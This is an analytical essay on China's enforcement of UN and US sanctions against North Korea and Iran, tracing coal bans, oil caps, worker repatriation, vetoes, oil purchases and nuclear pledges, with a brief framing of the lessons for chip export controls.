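1. **Whether China enforced when it mattered.** Beijing claims steady compliance at its own expense. The sceptics see temporary gestures, and those who regard China as a conditional partner expect enforcement to rise and fall with Chinese interests and American pressure. Trade figures with dates attached can separate these claims better than votes can.
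2. **Whether the leaks were policy.** The same smuggling network could survive because senior officials protect it, because local officials profit from it, or because nobody has the staff to stop it. What the authorities did after another government gave them names and addresses is the most telling evidence.
3. **Who chooses the target states.** China accepts the authority of the Security Council, where it has a veto, but not lists drawn up in Washington. In 2024 it backed a Russian proposal to make the North Korean sanctions subject to yearly renewal, which the United States opposed, according to Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. Under such a rule, a single veto could end the sanctions.
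4. **Whether outsiders may check.** China has hosted hundreds of chemical weapons inspections, yet its critics accuse it of obstructing the UN's investigators on North Korea. It may object to inspection of its conduct towards particular neighbours, to inspectors whom it considers to be under American influence, or to both.
5. **What carries over to chips.** Coal, missile parts and processors differ in how easily a smuggler can hide them, how many firms make them, and how much a target state's survival depends on them. China's interests in AI may also differ from its interests in the nuclear order, in which it already holds a privileged place.

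## North Korea: when China cut trade and when it let it return

Coal, oil and labour offer the clearest test of whether China enforced sanctions when it mattered. Coal is harder to hide than missile parts, which can fit in a suitcase. North Korea's coal exports filled hundreds of ships a year, and Chinese customs officers recorded what came ashore. Coal also earned North Korea a large share of its foreign currency, so stopping the trade would hurt both the North Korean government and the Chinese firms that depended on the trade.

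### How coal kept flowing in 2016

In 2015 Chinese buyers paid about $1 billion for more than 17 million tonnes of North Korean coal, according to *Recycling the Playbook* (2016), an article on 38 North, a specialist website about North Korea. Resolution 2270 of March 2016 banned such purchases, except for deals "exclusively for livelihood purposes" that raised no revenue for the weapons programmes.

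The resolution's text shows how loose this exception was. A state had to notify the sanctions committee in advance if it bought foreign coal shipped through the North Korean port of Rajin, but not if it bought North Korean coal for livelihood purposes. The clause also didn't specify who would decide whether a purchase qualified, so the decision fell to the buyer's government, which for North Korean coal was nearly always China's.

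Beijing argued that the coal qualified for the livelihood exemption because people used it to generate energy. It asked importers to sign a standard declaration that their purchases served livelihoods and had no link to the weapons programmes. 38 North found it unclear whether officials checked these declarations or punished anyone for lacking one. China did not reduce its purchases between March and November 2016, and in August it imported a record amount. As Berger had expected, it used the undefined term "livelihood" to justify continued purchases. American officials complained of a loophole, but Beijing saw the exemption as a deliberate part of the bargain.

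North Korea conducted its fifth nuclear test in September 2016, and after nearly three months of negotiation the Council adopted Resolution 2321. The law firm Steptoe points out that the resolution removed the livelihood exemption for coal but kept it for iron and iron ore. From January 2017 all countries together could buy no more than 7.5 million tonnes of North Korean coal a year, or $400 million worth, whichever limit they reached first. A smaller allowance of 1 million tonnes or $53.4 million covered the last weeks of 2016, according to UN News' *Security Council strengthens measures against DPRK's nuclear, ballistic missile activities* (2016). Buyers had to report their purchases every month and stop once the total reached 95 per cent of the annual limit.

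Above a price of about $53 a tonne, the limit on value stops the trade first, and below it the limit on weight does. A government that wanted as much coal as possible therefore had a reason to declare a low price. The resolution required the Panel of Experts to estimate the average price each month, but 38 North expected Beijing to insist on the low prices that Chinese firms paid and Washington to want world prices.

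38 North more seriously doubted that Beijing would restrain its own importers. Hundreds of companies in the border provinces of Liaoning and Jilin had bought North Korean coal in the previous five years, and many depended on it. In December 2016 China ordered a halt to coal imports for the rest of the year, which the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Hit With New Sanctions* recorded as compliance with the new resolution. 38 North thought the order would achieve little, because firms could delay deliveries for three weeks and resume in January under a fresh allowance. It found it "fanciful" to think that China would control so many firms for a whole year.

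### The cuts of 2017 and 2018

That forecast proved wrong within ten weeks. On 18 February 2017 China's commerce ministry and customs administration announced they would suspend all imports of North Korean coal until the end of the year. At the previous year's pace, importers would not have reached the UN limit until about May. In August, Resolution 2371 replaced the limit with a complete ban.

Niu (2024), in *Overview of the DPRK Sanctions Regime*, describes how the Chinese government carries out such decisions. The foreign ministry first sends a new resolution to the other ministries and to provincial governments, usually within two working days. It did so one day after the vote for both Resolution 2321, on 1 December 2016, and Resolution 2375, on 12 September 2017. The joint trade notices follow within days or weeks. In 2017 China also issued notices that barred new joint ventures with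 North Koreans, limited their work permits and closed North Korean businesses in China. These notices are administrative documents rather than laws, but Chinese firms must obey them.

China was much slower with dual-use goods. Niu found that ministries took two to eight months to publish the list of items that exporters could no longer sell. The list for Resolution 2371 came out in February 2018, six months after the vote. Niu attributes the delay to the number of agencies that must agree on technical items. There is no public record of the Chinese documents on financial sanctions. China therefore acted fastest and most openly on bulk goods, which are also the easiest for outsiders to track.

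Observers had reason to doubt that the notices would change much. In August 2017, Panda warned in *China's backing for North Korea sanctions is unlikely to turn the tide* that the expected loss of a third of North Korea's export revenue assumed full compliance, above all by China, which accounted for more than 85 per cent of North Korea's trade. Customs figures soon showed a sharp fall in trade. China bought $90.75 million of North Korean goods in October 2017, down from $145.8 million in September and the lowest monthly figure since available records began in January 2014, according to FXStreet's *China's trade with North Korea sinks in October after UN sanctions*. Chinese exports to North Korea fell to $244.2 million from $286.9 million a year earlier.

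In November 2017 China recorded no imports of North Korean coal, iron ore or lead, and no exports of petrol, jet fuel, diesel or fuel oil. In 2018, according to Chinese customs data, imports from North Korea fell 88 per cent, to about $210 million, and exports fell by about a third, to about $2.2 billion.

These figures come from the Chinese government, whose own conduct is in question, and some of the trade may have continued unrecorded. In late December 2017, The Diplomat relayed a South Korean newspaper's report that American satellites had detected Chinese-flagged ships transferring oil to North Korean vessels at sea about 30 times since October. One North Korean ship may also have delivered coal to a Chinese port in November, when Chinese customs recorded no coal imports from North Korea. Economists looked for effects inside North Korea to find out how much of the recorded fall in trade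 was real.

### What the sanctions did to the North Korean economy

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *The Economic Costs of Trade Sanctions* that if the banned trade had really stopped, the places that depended on it should have suffered most. Because North Korea publishes almost no economic statistics, they estimated which industries each county had by counting the firms that two state newspapers had mentioned since 2000. They compared these estimates with the list of banned products to work out how exposed each county was, and tracked factory activity using satellite measurements of light at night.

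Between 2013 and 2019, North Korean counties lost about 2.9 per cent more of their night light for each additional ten percentage points of exposure to the export bans. To convert light into output, Kim and colleagues used Chinese counties that resembled North Korean ones, where a 1 per cent change in light went with a change of about 0.42 per cent in economic output. A county at the 75th percentile of exposure was 34 percentage points more exposed than one at the 25th. Multiplying the three numbers (34 × 0.288 × 0.419) gives an extra loss of about 4.1 per cent of manufacturing output in the more exposed county.

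As a separate check, the researchers examined quarterly market prices for more than 70 products. Goods that North Korea could no longer legally import became about 38 per cent more expensive. These prices rose in other major cities but not in Pyongyang, which suggests that the leadership diverted supplies to the capital.

Comparing counties cannot show a loss that all of them shared. Kim and colleagues therefore built a model of trade among the counties and with the outside world, and estimated that the sanctions reduced North Korea's manufacturing output by 12.9 per cent and real income by about 15 per cent. In the same model, a ban on all foreign trade would have cut manufacturing output by 43.7 per cent. The sanctions did serious damage, but much more pressure was possible, and China could have applied most of it.

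The estimates depend on strong assumptions. The model does not let workers move between counties, and the data do not cover farms or services. Counties that relied on imported parts had been growing brighter at night before 2016, so the effect of losing those parts is hard to isolate. If the government subsidised the affected factories, the estimated fall in output shrinks to 9.6 per cent. Kim, Gibson and Boe‐Gibson (2024), in *Measurement errors in popular night lights data may bias estimated impacts*, also show that satellites blur light across neighbouring areas and record very dim places, of which North Korea has many, as dark.

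Other studies of night light also found damage. Kim Daul, a researcher in Seoul, estimated that luminosity fell by about 5.4 per cent a year after the stronger UN sanctions, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Dark North Korea*. A study of 25 cities, *Are economic sanctions against north korea effective?* (2021), found heavy losses in coal-mining areas. All of these studies use satellite images, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But the price data, which do not depend on satellites, also indicate that shortages followed the bans.

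*International Isolation and Regional Inequality* notes that before 2017, China's trade with North Korea had offset the restrictions other countries imposed. In 2017 it began to offset them much less, and the damage was still visible in 2019. This is hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese enforcement was only ever for show. It also weakens the excuse that Beijing could not control hundreds of small importers, at least for a cargo as bulky as coal.

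### Why China tightened

Three common explanations for why China cut trade are that it lost patience with North Korea's weapons tests, that the United States threatened Chinese banks, and that China feared a war on its border. The order of events helps distinguish between them.

| Date | What happened | What China did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January–September 2016 | Fourth and fifth nuclear tests | Voted for Resolution 2270; kept buying coal |
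| February 2017 | Missile test in Donald Trump's first month as president | Suspended coal imports |
| June–August 2017 | US Treasury moved against the Bank of Dandong; first intercontinental missile tests; Trump threatened "fire and fury" | Voted to ban coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test; Trump authorised penalties on foreign banks that handled North Korean trade | Voted to ban textiles and cap refined oil |
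| November–December 2017 | Test of a longer-range missile | Recorded no coal imports; voted for Resolution 2397 |
| March–June 2018 | Kim Jong Un met Xi Jinping and then Trump; nuclear and long-range tests paused | Began to call for sanctions relief |

North Korea's weapons tests explain when China voted for sanctions better than when it enforced them. China's imports of North Korean coal reached their record after four nuclear tests, only a month before the fifth in September 2016. The missiles North Korea tested in 2017 were its first that could reach the United States, but that range endangered China mainly because of how the United States might respond.

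The penalties on banks came too late to explain the coal suspension. China might have acted in anticipation of them, since Washington had already penalised a trading company in Dandong in September 2016. The threat to banks better explains China's actions in the autumn of 2017, when Reuters reported that China's central bank had told banks to stop serving new North Korean customers. But the UN's bans on coal, seafood and textiles were taking effect in the same months, so the effects of the two pressures are hard to separate.

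Fear of war could explain why China first tightened enforcement and then loosened it. American threats grew through 2017 and faded once Trump agreed to meet Kim. China's enforcement loosened even though Washington kept its legal power to penalise foreign banks. This does not cleanly separate fear of war from fear of bank penalties, because Trump became less eager to impose new penalties during the talks, so both threats declined together. Trump also offered rewards. In April 2017 he suggested that it made no sense to call China a currency manipulator while it was helping with North Korea.

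China enforced the bans when North Korean tests coincided with a credible American threat and some hope of a deal with Washington. The evidence doesn't show exactly how much each of these contributed. China was bound by the same resolutions in 2019 as in early 2018 but enforced them less strictly, which counts against the view that it complied steadily on principle. Its earlier enforcement also counts against the claim that China would never put real pressure on North Korea.

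### Coal returns by sea

China kept its coal ban after the 2018 summits, and legal imports did not resume, but North Korean ships still brought coal into Chinese waters. In April 2020, Nichols of Reuters described photographs in the annual report of the UN Panel of Experts. One showed ten North Korean vessels anchored near the port of Lianyungang on 15 September 2019. Another showed eight off Ningbo-Zhoushan on 10 October, several of them carrying banned coal. Others showed floating cranes moving coal between ships. The panel estimated that North Korea earned hundreds of millions of dollars from exports by sea in 2019, mostly from coal and sand.

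A Security Council member also told the panel that it had several times alerted Chinese warships in real time to suspected smugglers entering China's waters. China's foreign ministry replied that it had always dealt with such matters according to the resolutions, and that the information came from "a member state" and was not the panel's own opinion. The ministry's point about the source was fair, since the member state was probably one with an interest in embarrassing Beijing. But the ministry did not explain what a group of North Korean coal ships was doing beside one of the world's busiest ports, where they would have been hard to miss.

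The law did not always require China to seize suspect ships. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)*, a state "shall" seize a ship in its ports if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the ship carried banned goods, but only "may" do so in its territorial waters, which reach 12 nautical miles from the coast. China therefore had no duty to seize a North Korean ship that unloaded at sea. It still had to inspect North Korean cargo in its waters, because Resolution 2270 requires states to inspect such cargo anywhere in their territory and makes no exception for ships that stay out of port.

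Beijing had even less excuse in the case of the *Hoe Ryong*, a North Korean cargo ship that Resolution 2270 named as an asset of Ocean Maritime Management. The Diplomat's *Sanctioned and Sailing Through Chinese Waters* used tracking data to follow it to the Zhoushan area five times between the start of 2020 and the spring of 2022. The ship often broadcast its name and position on the way. The Panel of Experts published photographs from a 2021 voyage that show the ship arriving low in the water and later floating high, and concluded that it had unloaded North Korean coal.

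When the panel asked about the visit, China replied that there was "no record of port calls". This addresses only China's duty to seize suspected smugglers in port. Because the *Hoe Ryong* was on the UN list, states also had to freeze it as an asset if it entered their territory. Resolution 2397 also requires any state with information about a listed ship in its territory to tell the sanctions committee what it did about the ship. The Diplomat knew of no public report, up to 2022, that China had intercepted a suspected North Korean smuggler in its waters. China may have intercepted ships without publicising it, but the *Hoe Ryong* kept returning.

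### Workers who were due home by December 2019

North Korea also earns money by sending its citizens to work abroad and taking much of their pay. Resolution 2371 froze the number of work permits (UN News, *UN Security Council toughens sanctions on DPR Korea over ballistic missile launches*), and Resolution 2397 ordered states to send the workers home by 22 December 2019. The first draft of Resolution 2397 gave states 12 months, but a last-minute change made it 24, according to Reuters (2017). The United States believed that nearly 100,000 North Koreans were working abroad, half of them in China, and that they earned Pyongyang about $500 million a year.

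The resolution asked each state for a progress report after 15 months and a final report after 27 months. If a state had sent home less than half of its North Korean workers in the first year, the progress report was to explain why. In January 2020 a senior American official said that China had failed to send everyone home. In March China told the committee, in a letter that Nichols saw and reported on, that it had finished sending the workers home on time. It asked the committee to keep the letter private.

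The pandemic makes it harder to judge what happened after the deadline. North Korea sealed its borders in early 2020, so workers still in China could not easily have left even if Beijing had wanted them to. But the deadline had already passed by then, so the closure does not excuse a failure to meet it. Days before the deadline, China and Russia had circulated a draft resolution that would have cancelled the order to send workers home, along with the bans on seafood and textiles. China soon afterwards claimed to have carried out the order. Analysts still count workers in China among North Korea's sources of income in late 2026, six years after the final reports were due.

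### The oil cap, in barrels and in tonnes

Two governments can disagree about whether the same oil deliveries to North Korea broke the rules. Resolution 2397 limits the country's imports of refined products, such as petrol and diesel, to 500,000 barrels a year. Reuters described this as a ban on nearly 90 per cent of the trade, which implies earlier imports of roughly 4.5 million barrels a year. Suppliers must report their sales every 30 days. UN officials notify all states when the total reaches 75, 90 and 95 per cent of the cap, and suppliers must stop selling at 95 per cent.

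China submitted its reports regularly, but in tonnes. Converting tonnes to barrels requires assuming a density for the product. The Council had avoided this problem for crude oil by setting the cap at 4 million barrels or 525,000 tonnes, but it gave the cap on refined products only in barrels.

Suppose that suppliers report 65,000 tonnes in a year, a figure chosen here purely for illustration. Typical industry conversion rates give these results.

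| If the fuel is | Barrels per tonne | 65,000 tonnes equals | Result under the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Petrol | 8.35 | 543,000 barrels | Over the cap |
| Kerosene | 7.88 | 512,000 barrels | Over the cap |
| Diesel | 7.46 | 485,000 barrels | Past 95 per cent; sales must stop |
| Heavy fuel oil | 6.35 | 413,000 barrels | Past 75 per cent; sales may continue |

A supplier who wants to keep selling will argue for a low conversion rate, or that nobody can apply any rate until the committee agrees on one. According to Niu, China and Russia reportedly used the dispute over conversion to obstruct a notice that the cap had been reached. Without the notice, no state had to stop selling. Since the committee works by consensus, one or two members could keep the question open indefinitely.

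But the conversion rate only matters for reported deliveries. In July 2018 the United States told the committee that North Korean tankers had brought in smuggled fuel at least 89 times in the first five months of the year. Nobody had measured the cargoes, so the Americans calculated what the ships could have carried. If the tankers were 90 per cent full, they delivered about 1.37 million barrels, and if they were half full, about 760,000. Even at one-third full, they would have used up the year's allowance by the end of May. China and Russia blocked the American request to declare the cap breached and asked for more evidence.

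Their request had some basis, because the estimate rested on a guess about how full the ships were, which affects the total far more than the choice of conversion rate. Ship-to-ship transfers also hide where oil comes from, and not all of it came from Chinese sellers. But the Americans could show a breach without a precise figure, because the tankers would have had to sail about two-thirds empty for the total to stay near the cap. If the same pace held all year, smuggling would have brought in between 1.8 and 3.3 million barrels. That is several times the legal limit but less than North Korea had bought before, which suggests that the cap still reduced supply.

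China gave up even less on crude oil. Chinese customs had stopped publishing figures for crude sales to North Korea years earlier, but industry sources quoted by Reuters estimated that an old pipeline carried about 520,000 tonnes a year. The cap of 525,000 tonnes was almost exactly what China was thought to supply already, so China had accepted a limit that required little of it, as it had with coal in 2016.

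### The veto of May 2022

China's votes on sanctions changed after its enforcement did. On 26 May 2022 the Security Council voted on an American draft that would have lowered the annual cap on crude oil to 3 million barrels and the cap on refined products to 375,000. Thirteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed it, the first time since 2006 that either had vetoed sanctions on North Korea.

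North Korea had resumed launches of intercontinental missiles earlier that year. China had voted for Resolution 2397 after North Korea launched one in November 2017, and that resolution said the Council would restrict oil further if North Korea launched another. China complained in 2022 that the United States should have eased some sanctions when North Korea paused its tests. The complaint has some merit, since North Korea had received no sanctions relief from the Council for its pause. But by blocking the draft, China also went back on a commitment it had voted for.

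The two votes are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the record. The tests that prompted them were similar, so the tests alone cannot explain why China voted for sanctions in 2017 and against them in 2022. Between the votes, the American threat of war had faded, relations between Washington and Beijing had become much worse, and Russia had invaded Ukraine and no longer wanted to help the United States. China still had to enforce everything it had approved up to 2017, but the veto ended the practice of answering each major test with stricter rules.

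### Trade in 2025 and 2026

Recorded trade between China and North Korea collapsed during the pandemic and has since returned to about its pre-pandemic level. It rose by 25.4 per cent in 2025 to $2.73 billion, according to AFP's *China-North Korea trade recovers to near pre-pandemic levels* (2026). That equals about a tenth of North Korea's 2024 GDP, which DW's *How China keeps North Korea's economy alive* (2026) gives as $26.6 billion. AsiaOne's *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026) reports that trade reached $2.53 billion in the first ten months of 2026, putting it on course to pass the 2019 total of $2.79 billion. A new bridge opened at Dandong in October after standing idle for 12 years. But trade fell that month to $254 million from nearly $300 million in September, according to Sokolin (2026), in *North Korea's trade with China slumps despite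 new bridge opening*.

The main bans were already in force by 2019, so a return to that year's level is not a return to trade before sanctions. In 2016 the two countries traded more than $5 billion of goods. The balance between China's sales and purchases has changed even more than the total. In the first ten months of 2026, China sold nearly $2 billion of goods to North Korea and bought only a little over $500 million. At that rate, its official purchases for the year would be about a fifth of what North Korea earned from all its exports before the 2017 bans.

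Much of what China now buys from North Korea is legal. Wigs, false beards and eyelashes are among the main items, along with some minerals. *Tungsten and eyelashes* (Ji 2026) attributes the growth in Chinese imports to hair and tungsten. The UN bans on North Korean minerals do not name tungsten, although it is used in weapons and semiconductors. North Korea's exports to China rose by 54.1 per cent in the first half of 2026, the Thai news service RYT9 reported in July. Exports can rise that much without breaching sanctions if North Korea sells more of the goods that the Security Council never banned.

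China's exports to North Korea are harder to defend. Resolution 2397 bans supplying the country with vehicles or electrical equipment, directly or indirectly, but recent visitors told Reuters that Chinese cars and smartphones have become common in Pyongyang. Official Chinese data for August 2026 even list leisure goods that are probably under sanctions, according to *North Korean trade with China rises 3.7% in August* (Sokolin and Hou, 2026). If that is right, some Chinese exporters no longer feel they need to hide such sales from customs.

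Industrial goods seem to face tighter limits than consumer goods. Lim Soo-ho, an analyst at a think tank run by South Korea's spy agency, told the Associated Press that restrictions on machinery and parts remain a major obstacle to North Korea's growth (*What to know about North Korean leader Kim's summit*, ABC News, 2026). South Korean researchers also think that large joint projects and organised tourism will remain difficult until the sanctions are eased. China has let consumer goods through while still withholding some of what North Korea most wants. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, considers any change in this the "real test" of how far Xi will go for Kim.

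### Russia as a second patron

Since 2023 North Korea has had another large customer in Russia, which has bought shells and missiles for the war in Ukraine. North Korea has also sent soldiers to fight for Russia, and in 2024 the two countries signed a mutual defence pact. In return for the arms and troops, North Korea has probably received money, fuel and military technology. Official trade figures mostly leave out these deals and North Korea's income from hacking.

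Measured by its share of official trade, China's economic hold on North Korea has grown, from more than 85 per cent in 2017 to about 98 per cent in 2025. Russia cannot easily replace China because it does not make the same range of food, household goods and vehicles. Satellite images from late November 2026 showed dozens of heavy trucks waiting at the new Dandong bridge, but only a handful of vehicles on a road bridge to Russia that had opened in September.

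Kim appears to understand this. In the first week of December 2026 he made the first state visit to China by a North Korean leader since 1982 (Seiler 2026, *Kim Jong-un's State Visit*). *China's Xi helps Kim Jong Un eclipse Putin* (Feng 2026) concludes that Xi has won the contest for Kim's loyalty. According to *North Korea draws closer to China as Russia ties deepen* (Bahk 2026), Beijing provides trade and political support while Moscow provides military backing. Kim also has reason to prepare for the end of the war in Ukraine, when Russia may need North Korea less.

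China's large share of North Korea's trade gives it leverage only if it is prepared to cut that trade. *What Kim's state visit reveals about China's evolving priorities on North Korea* (CNA, 2026) reports analysts' view that closer ties do not necessarily give Beijing more influence over Pyongyang. When China stopped buying North Korean coal in 2017, North Korea had no other country to turn to. If China did the same now, Russian payments would replace part of the lost income, and Russia already supplies refined petroleum, the product that China would be most likely to withhold. China could still do great harm to the North Korean economy, but it would gain less by doing so than in 2017 and would risk pushing a neighbour closer to Moscow.

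## Iran: what China gave up and what it kept

China mainly wants Iran's oil. The two countries share no border, so the collapse of Iran's government would not send refugees into China or bring American troops closer to it, as a collapse in North Korea could. The United States has also bargained with China in more detail over Iran than over North Korea, often tying offers and threats to particular Chinese sales. That makes it easier to see what China wanted in return for denying Iran something, and how well it kept its side of the deal.

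### The nuclear pledge of 1997

In 1985 the United States and China signed an agreement that would let American companies sell nuclear reactors to China. Congress stopped it from taking effect until the president certified that China was not helping other states acquire nuclear weapons, and added conditions after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. For years no president made that certification. China had given Pakistan's weapons programme critical help in the 1980s, and in the 1990s it had nuclear projects under way in Iran. The agreement took effect in March 1998, almost 13 years after it was signed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*.

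The Clinton administration used the stalled agreement as an incentive. Talks began in early 1995 and ended on 29 October 1997, the day Bill Clinton met Jiang Zemin at the White House. In *Einhorn on PRC Nonproliferation* (1998), Robert Einhorn, a State Department nonproliferation official, told Congress that China had suspended the sale of two power reactors to Iran, cancelled a uranium conversion plant, turned down requests for other sensitive equipment and promised no new nuclear cooperation. The conversion plant was probably the most useful of these items for a weapons programme, because such plants turn processed ore into the gas that centrifuges enrich. The reactors were a smaller concession, because China had already suspended that sale in 1995, citing difficulties over the site.

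China kept two projects it had already started: a very low-power research reactor at Isfahan and a factory for the zirconium tubes that hold reactor fuel. Einhorn thought neither would help Iran build a weapon.

The cancelled trade was legal, since Iran belonged to the NPT and its dealings with China were under IAEA safeguards. A voluntary promise is compatible with Beijing's view that only the Security Council can impose sanctions, but China went well beyond what any UN body required. The Arms Control Association's *Following Summit, Clinton Looks To Activate Sino-U.S. Nuclear Accord* reports that China gave its assurance in a written document on condition that it stay secret, and that American officials accepted this in order to get Iran mentioned by name. Clinton publicly listed Iran among the "rogue states" on the same day (the Wisconsin Project's *China* reproduces his remarks), but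 China could deny Iran technology without endorsing that list.

In return, Washington made China eligible to buy American nuclear technology. Each export still needed a licence, and Einhorn told Congress that the United States could withhold new licences or revoke old ones if China broke its word. This gave China a reason to keep its promise after the agreement took effect. Washington gave up little, since American firms stood to gain from a market that Einhorn valued at several billion dollars. China eventually used its new access, ordering four reactors from Westinghouse in 2007.

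Threats helped too. In early 1996, after a Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for enriching uranium, Washington froze its export bank's loans to China for three months. That May, China promised not to assist any nuclear facility without IAEA inspection.

The bargain left out missiles and chemicals. Congress had made the reactor agreement conditional only on China's nuclear conduct, and Einhorn argued that new demands would be "moving the goalposts". China continued to send missile components to Iran. At the summit it refused to promise an end to sales of anti-ship cruise missiles, which it had previously linked to American arms sales to Taiwan. The Arms Control Association (1998) reported that China had given that assurance by January 1998. Beijing apparently saw each kind of weapons technology as something to bargain over separately.

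### How far the pledge held

China never delivered the power reactors or the conversion plant. The Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* traces American doubts after 1997 through official reports and testimony. These doubts concerned smaller dealings involving materials, contacts and experts, not a new reactor. In February 2001 the CIA director's regular report to Congress dropped an earlier statement that China appeared to be keeping its pledge. Two years later the director, George Tenet, warned that Chinese firms "may be backing away" from it. He blamed the firms rather than the Chinese government. An Iranian opposition group also alleged that Chinese experts were working at a uranium mine and at a centrifuge facility near Isfahan.

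In 2006 diplomats revealed that Iran had used uranium gas from China to speed up its enrichment work. The gas may have come from the 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium that China supplied to Iran in 1991, six years before the pledge, in which case supplying it did not breach the pledge.

China's restraint slowed Iran without stopping it. Iran built the conversion plant itself, reportedly from drawings that China had handed over before cancelling the delivery. It also got centrifuge technology from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, whose country's bomb programme China had helped.

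The 1997 pledge is still the clearest case of China denying a technology to a partner in return for something it wanted. But Iran was less valuable to China then than it later became, because China bought little Iranian oil at the time.

### Four resolutions that spared the oil trade

After an opposition group exposed Iran's enrichment programme in 2002, the United States wanted the IAEA to report Iran to the Security Council. China preferred to keep the matter at the IAEA, which could not impose sanctions. It abstained when the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, but voted to report Iran to the Council in February 2006 and voted for sanctions that December.

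China narrowed the resolutions before it voted for them. In 2007 it joined Russia in objecting to a ban on Iran's arms imports and to limits on export credit guarantees, which governments use to insure firms that sell abroad. Resolution 1747 banned Iran's arms exports instead. In January 2008 China's foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, reportedly accepted a third resolution only once the draft no longer included an arms import ban or new asset freezes on Iranian banks and military units. The final text called on states to exercise "vigilance" over export credits and Iranian banks.

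In 2010 China opposed any measure against Iran's oil and gas industry, and Resolution 1929 only noted a potential link between Iran's energy revenue and its nuclear work. But China accepted a ban on selling Iran major weapons, which it had resisted in the two previous rounds. Over four years it gave up a legal arms market but protected its energy trade completely.

China also let unrelated disputes with the United States interrupt the talks. It skipped a meeting in Berlin in October 2007 on the day the US Congress gave the Dalai Lama a medal. A year later, after the United States announced arms sales to Taiwan, China blocked a conference call among the six governments negotiating over Iran. It eventually returned to the talks both times.

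China came under pressure from several directions before the 2010 vote. Russia had moved closer to the American position, which left China more isolated. American officials warned Beijing that Israel might bomb Iran, and Israeli officials also travelled to Beijing. Washington asked Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to offer China more oil, though China refused an explicit deal. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, later told Congress that China "went along" only after much diplomacy and "arm twisting". Russia's position may have mattered most, since China has never vetoed sanctions on Iran or North Korea without Russia. When China vetoed sanctions on North Korea in 2022, Russia vetoed them too.

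### Oilfields, waivers and the Bank of Kunlun

Because the UN had spared Iran's energy industry, the United States, the European Union and others imposed their own restrictions on it. They feared that Chinese companies would take over the projects that Western ones abandoned. This had already begun in June 2009, when the Chinese state oil company CNPC signed a $4.7 billion contract for part of the South Pars gas field, reportedly replacing the French company Total.

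In September 2010 Einhorn visited Beijing with a list of Chinese companies and banks suspected of violating UN sanctions, and urged China's oil companies to stop or limit their investments in Iran. China's foreign ministry replied publicly that China was following the letter of the UN resolutions. But by October the government had reportedly given its companies informal orders to slow down. CNPC suspended work at one oilfield, Sinopec delayed another, and a third state company withdrew its team from a gas field. By August 2011 CNPC had reportedly spent $18 million at South Pars, less than 0.5% of the contract's value, and Iranian officials repeatedly threatened to cancel the contract.

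China gave Washington some of what it asked for without saying so in public, both in the order to slow down and in the secret pledge of 1997. It made no such concession over petrol, which Iran had to import because it lacked refining capacity. By August 2010 Chinese suppliers provided about half of those imports.

The United States next targeted Iran's crude oil sales. Under a December 2011 law, foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil risked losing access to the American financial system unless their country had "significantly reduced" its purchases. This exemption lasted 180 days and could be renewed. China received one in June 2012 and three renewals by the end of 2013.

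China's purchases of Iranian crude oil fell 21 per cent in 2012, from about 555,000 barrels a day in 2011. But the Congressional Research Service attributes the cut in early 2012 to a dispute over prices and payment terms. American pressure may have contributed indirectly, because other buyers were leaving and Chinese companies could demand better terms from Iran. Purchases fell only 2.2 per cent in 2013, and Washington renewed China's exemption twice that year. China also bought much more Iranian fuel oil, which the sanctions did not cover.

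The law let both governments avoid a fight over China's largest banks, which neither wanted to see sanctioned, so it would be generous to call this a trade of oil for waivers. After Iran and the six powers reached an interim nuclear deal in November 2013, Chinese purchases of Iranian oil rose by 29 per cent.

In July 2012 the US Treasury cut off one Chinese bank, the CNPC subsidiary Bank of Kunlun, from the US financial system for continuing to handle large transactions for Iranian banks. By November 2013 Kunlun reportedly held $22 billion in payments for Iranian oil. According to Bloomberg's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*, Beijing used Kunlun to shield its most important lenders from the Iranian business. Those lenders have a history of obeying American sanctions on Iran and North Korea. The threat of secondary sanctions kept the biggest banks out of the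 trade but did not stop the payments.

### Redesigning the Arak reactor

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, China took on a technical task involving a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor, fueled with natural uranium, that Iran was building near the city of Arak. Such reactors are good at making plutonium for weapons, and this one could have produced enough for one or two bombs a year. Iran agreed to remove the reactor's core vessel, fill it with concrete, and rebuild the reactor with half the power and slightly enriched fuel. The new design would have produced at most about a kilogram of plutonium a year, in a form less suitable for bombs.

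China and the United States jointly led the group of governments that oversaw the redesign of the Arak reactor, and in 2017 a Chinese state nuclear company signed a contract to help with it. Britain replaced the United States in that role after Trump left the nuclear deal in 2018. In 2020 the United States ended the waiver that had protected foreign companies working at Arak from US sanctions. The reactor was still unfinished when Israel bombed it in June 2025.

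The Arak redesign suited Beijing because Iran had consented to it and a Chinese company was being paid to help carry it out. China could make Iran's nuclear programme less dangerous without refusing its partner anything. Giving up a profitable trade that Iran wants to continue would be harder for China, and its purchases of Iranian oil since 2018 are more direct evidence of whether it would do so.

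### Small refineries and disguised oil

The United States restored its oil sanctions on Iran in November 2018. It exempted a limited amount of Chinese purchases until May 2019 and then demanded that they stop. China's state oil companies, which do business worldwide, largely withdrew from the trade, and independent refineries took it over. These refineries, which traders call "teapots" because most are small, sell mainly within China and have less to lose from American penalties. They account for about 90 per cent of Chinese purchases of Iranian crude.

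China imported about 1.38 million barrels of oil a day from Iran in 2025, according to the shipping-data firm Kpler. That was only 7 per cent less than in 2024, Iran International reported, although the United States began blacklisting Chinese refineries in March 2025. China took roughly 90 per cent of Iran's oil exports.

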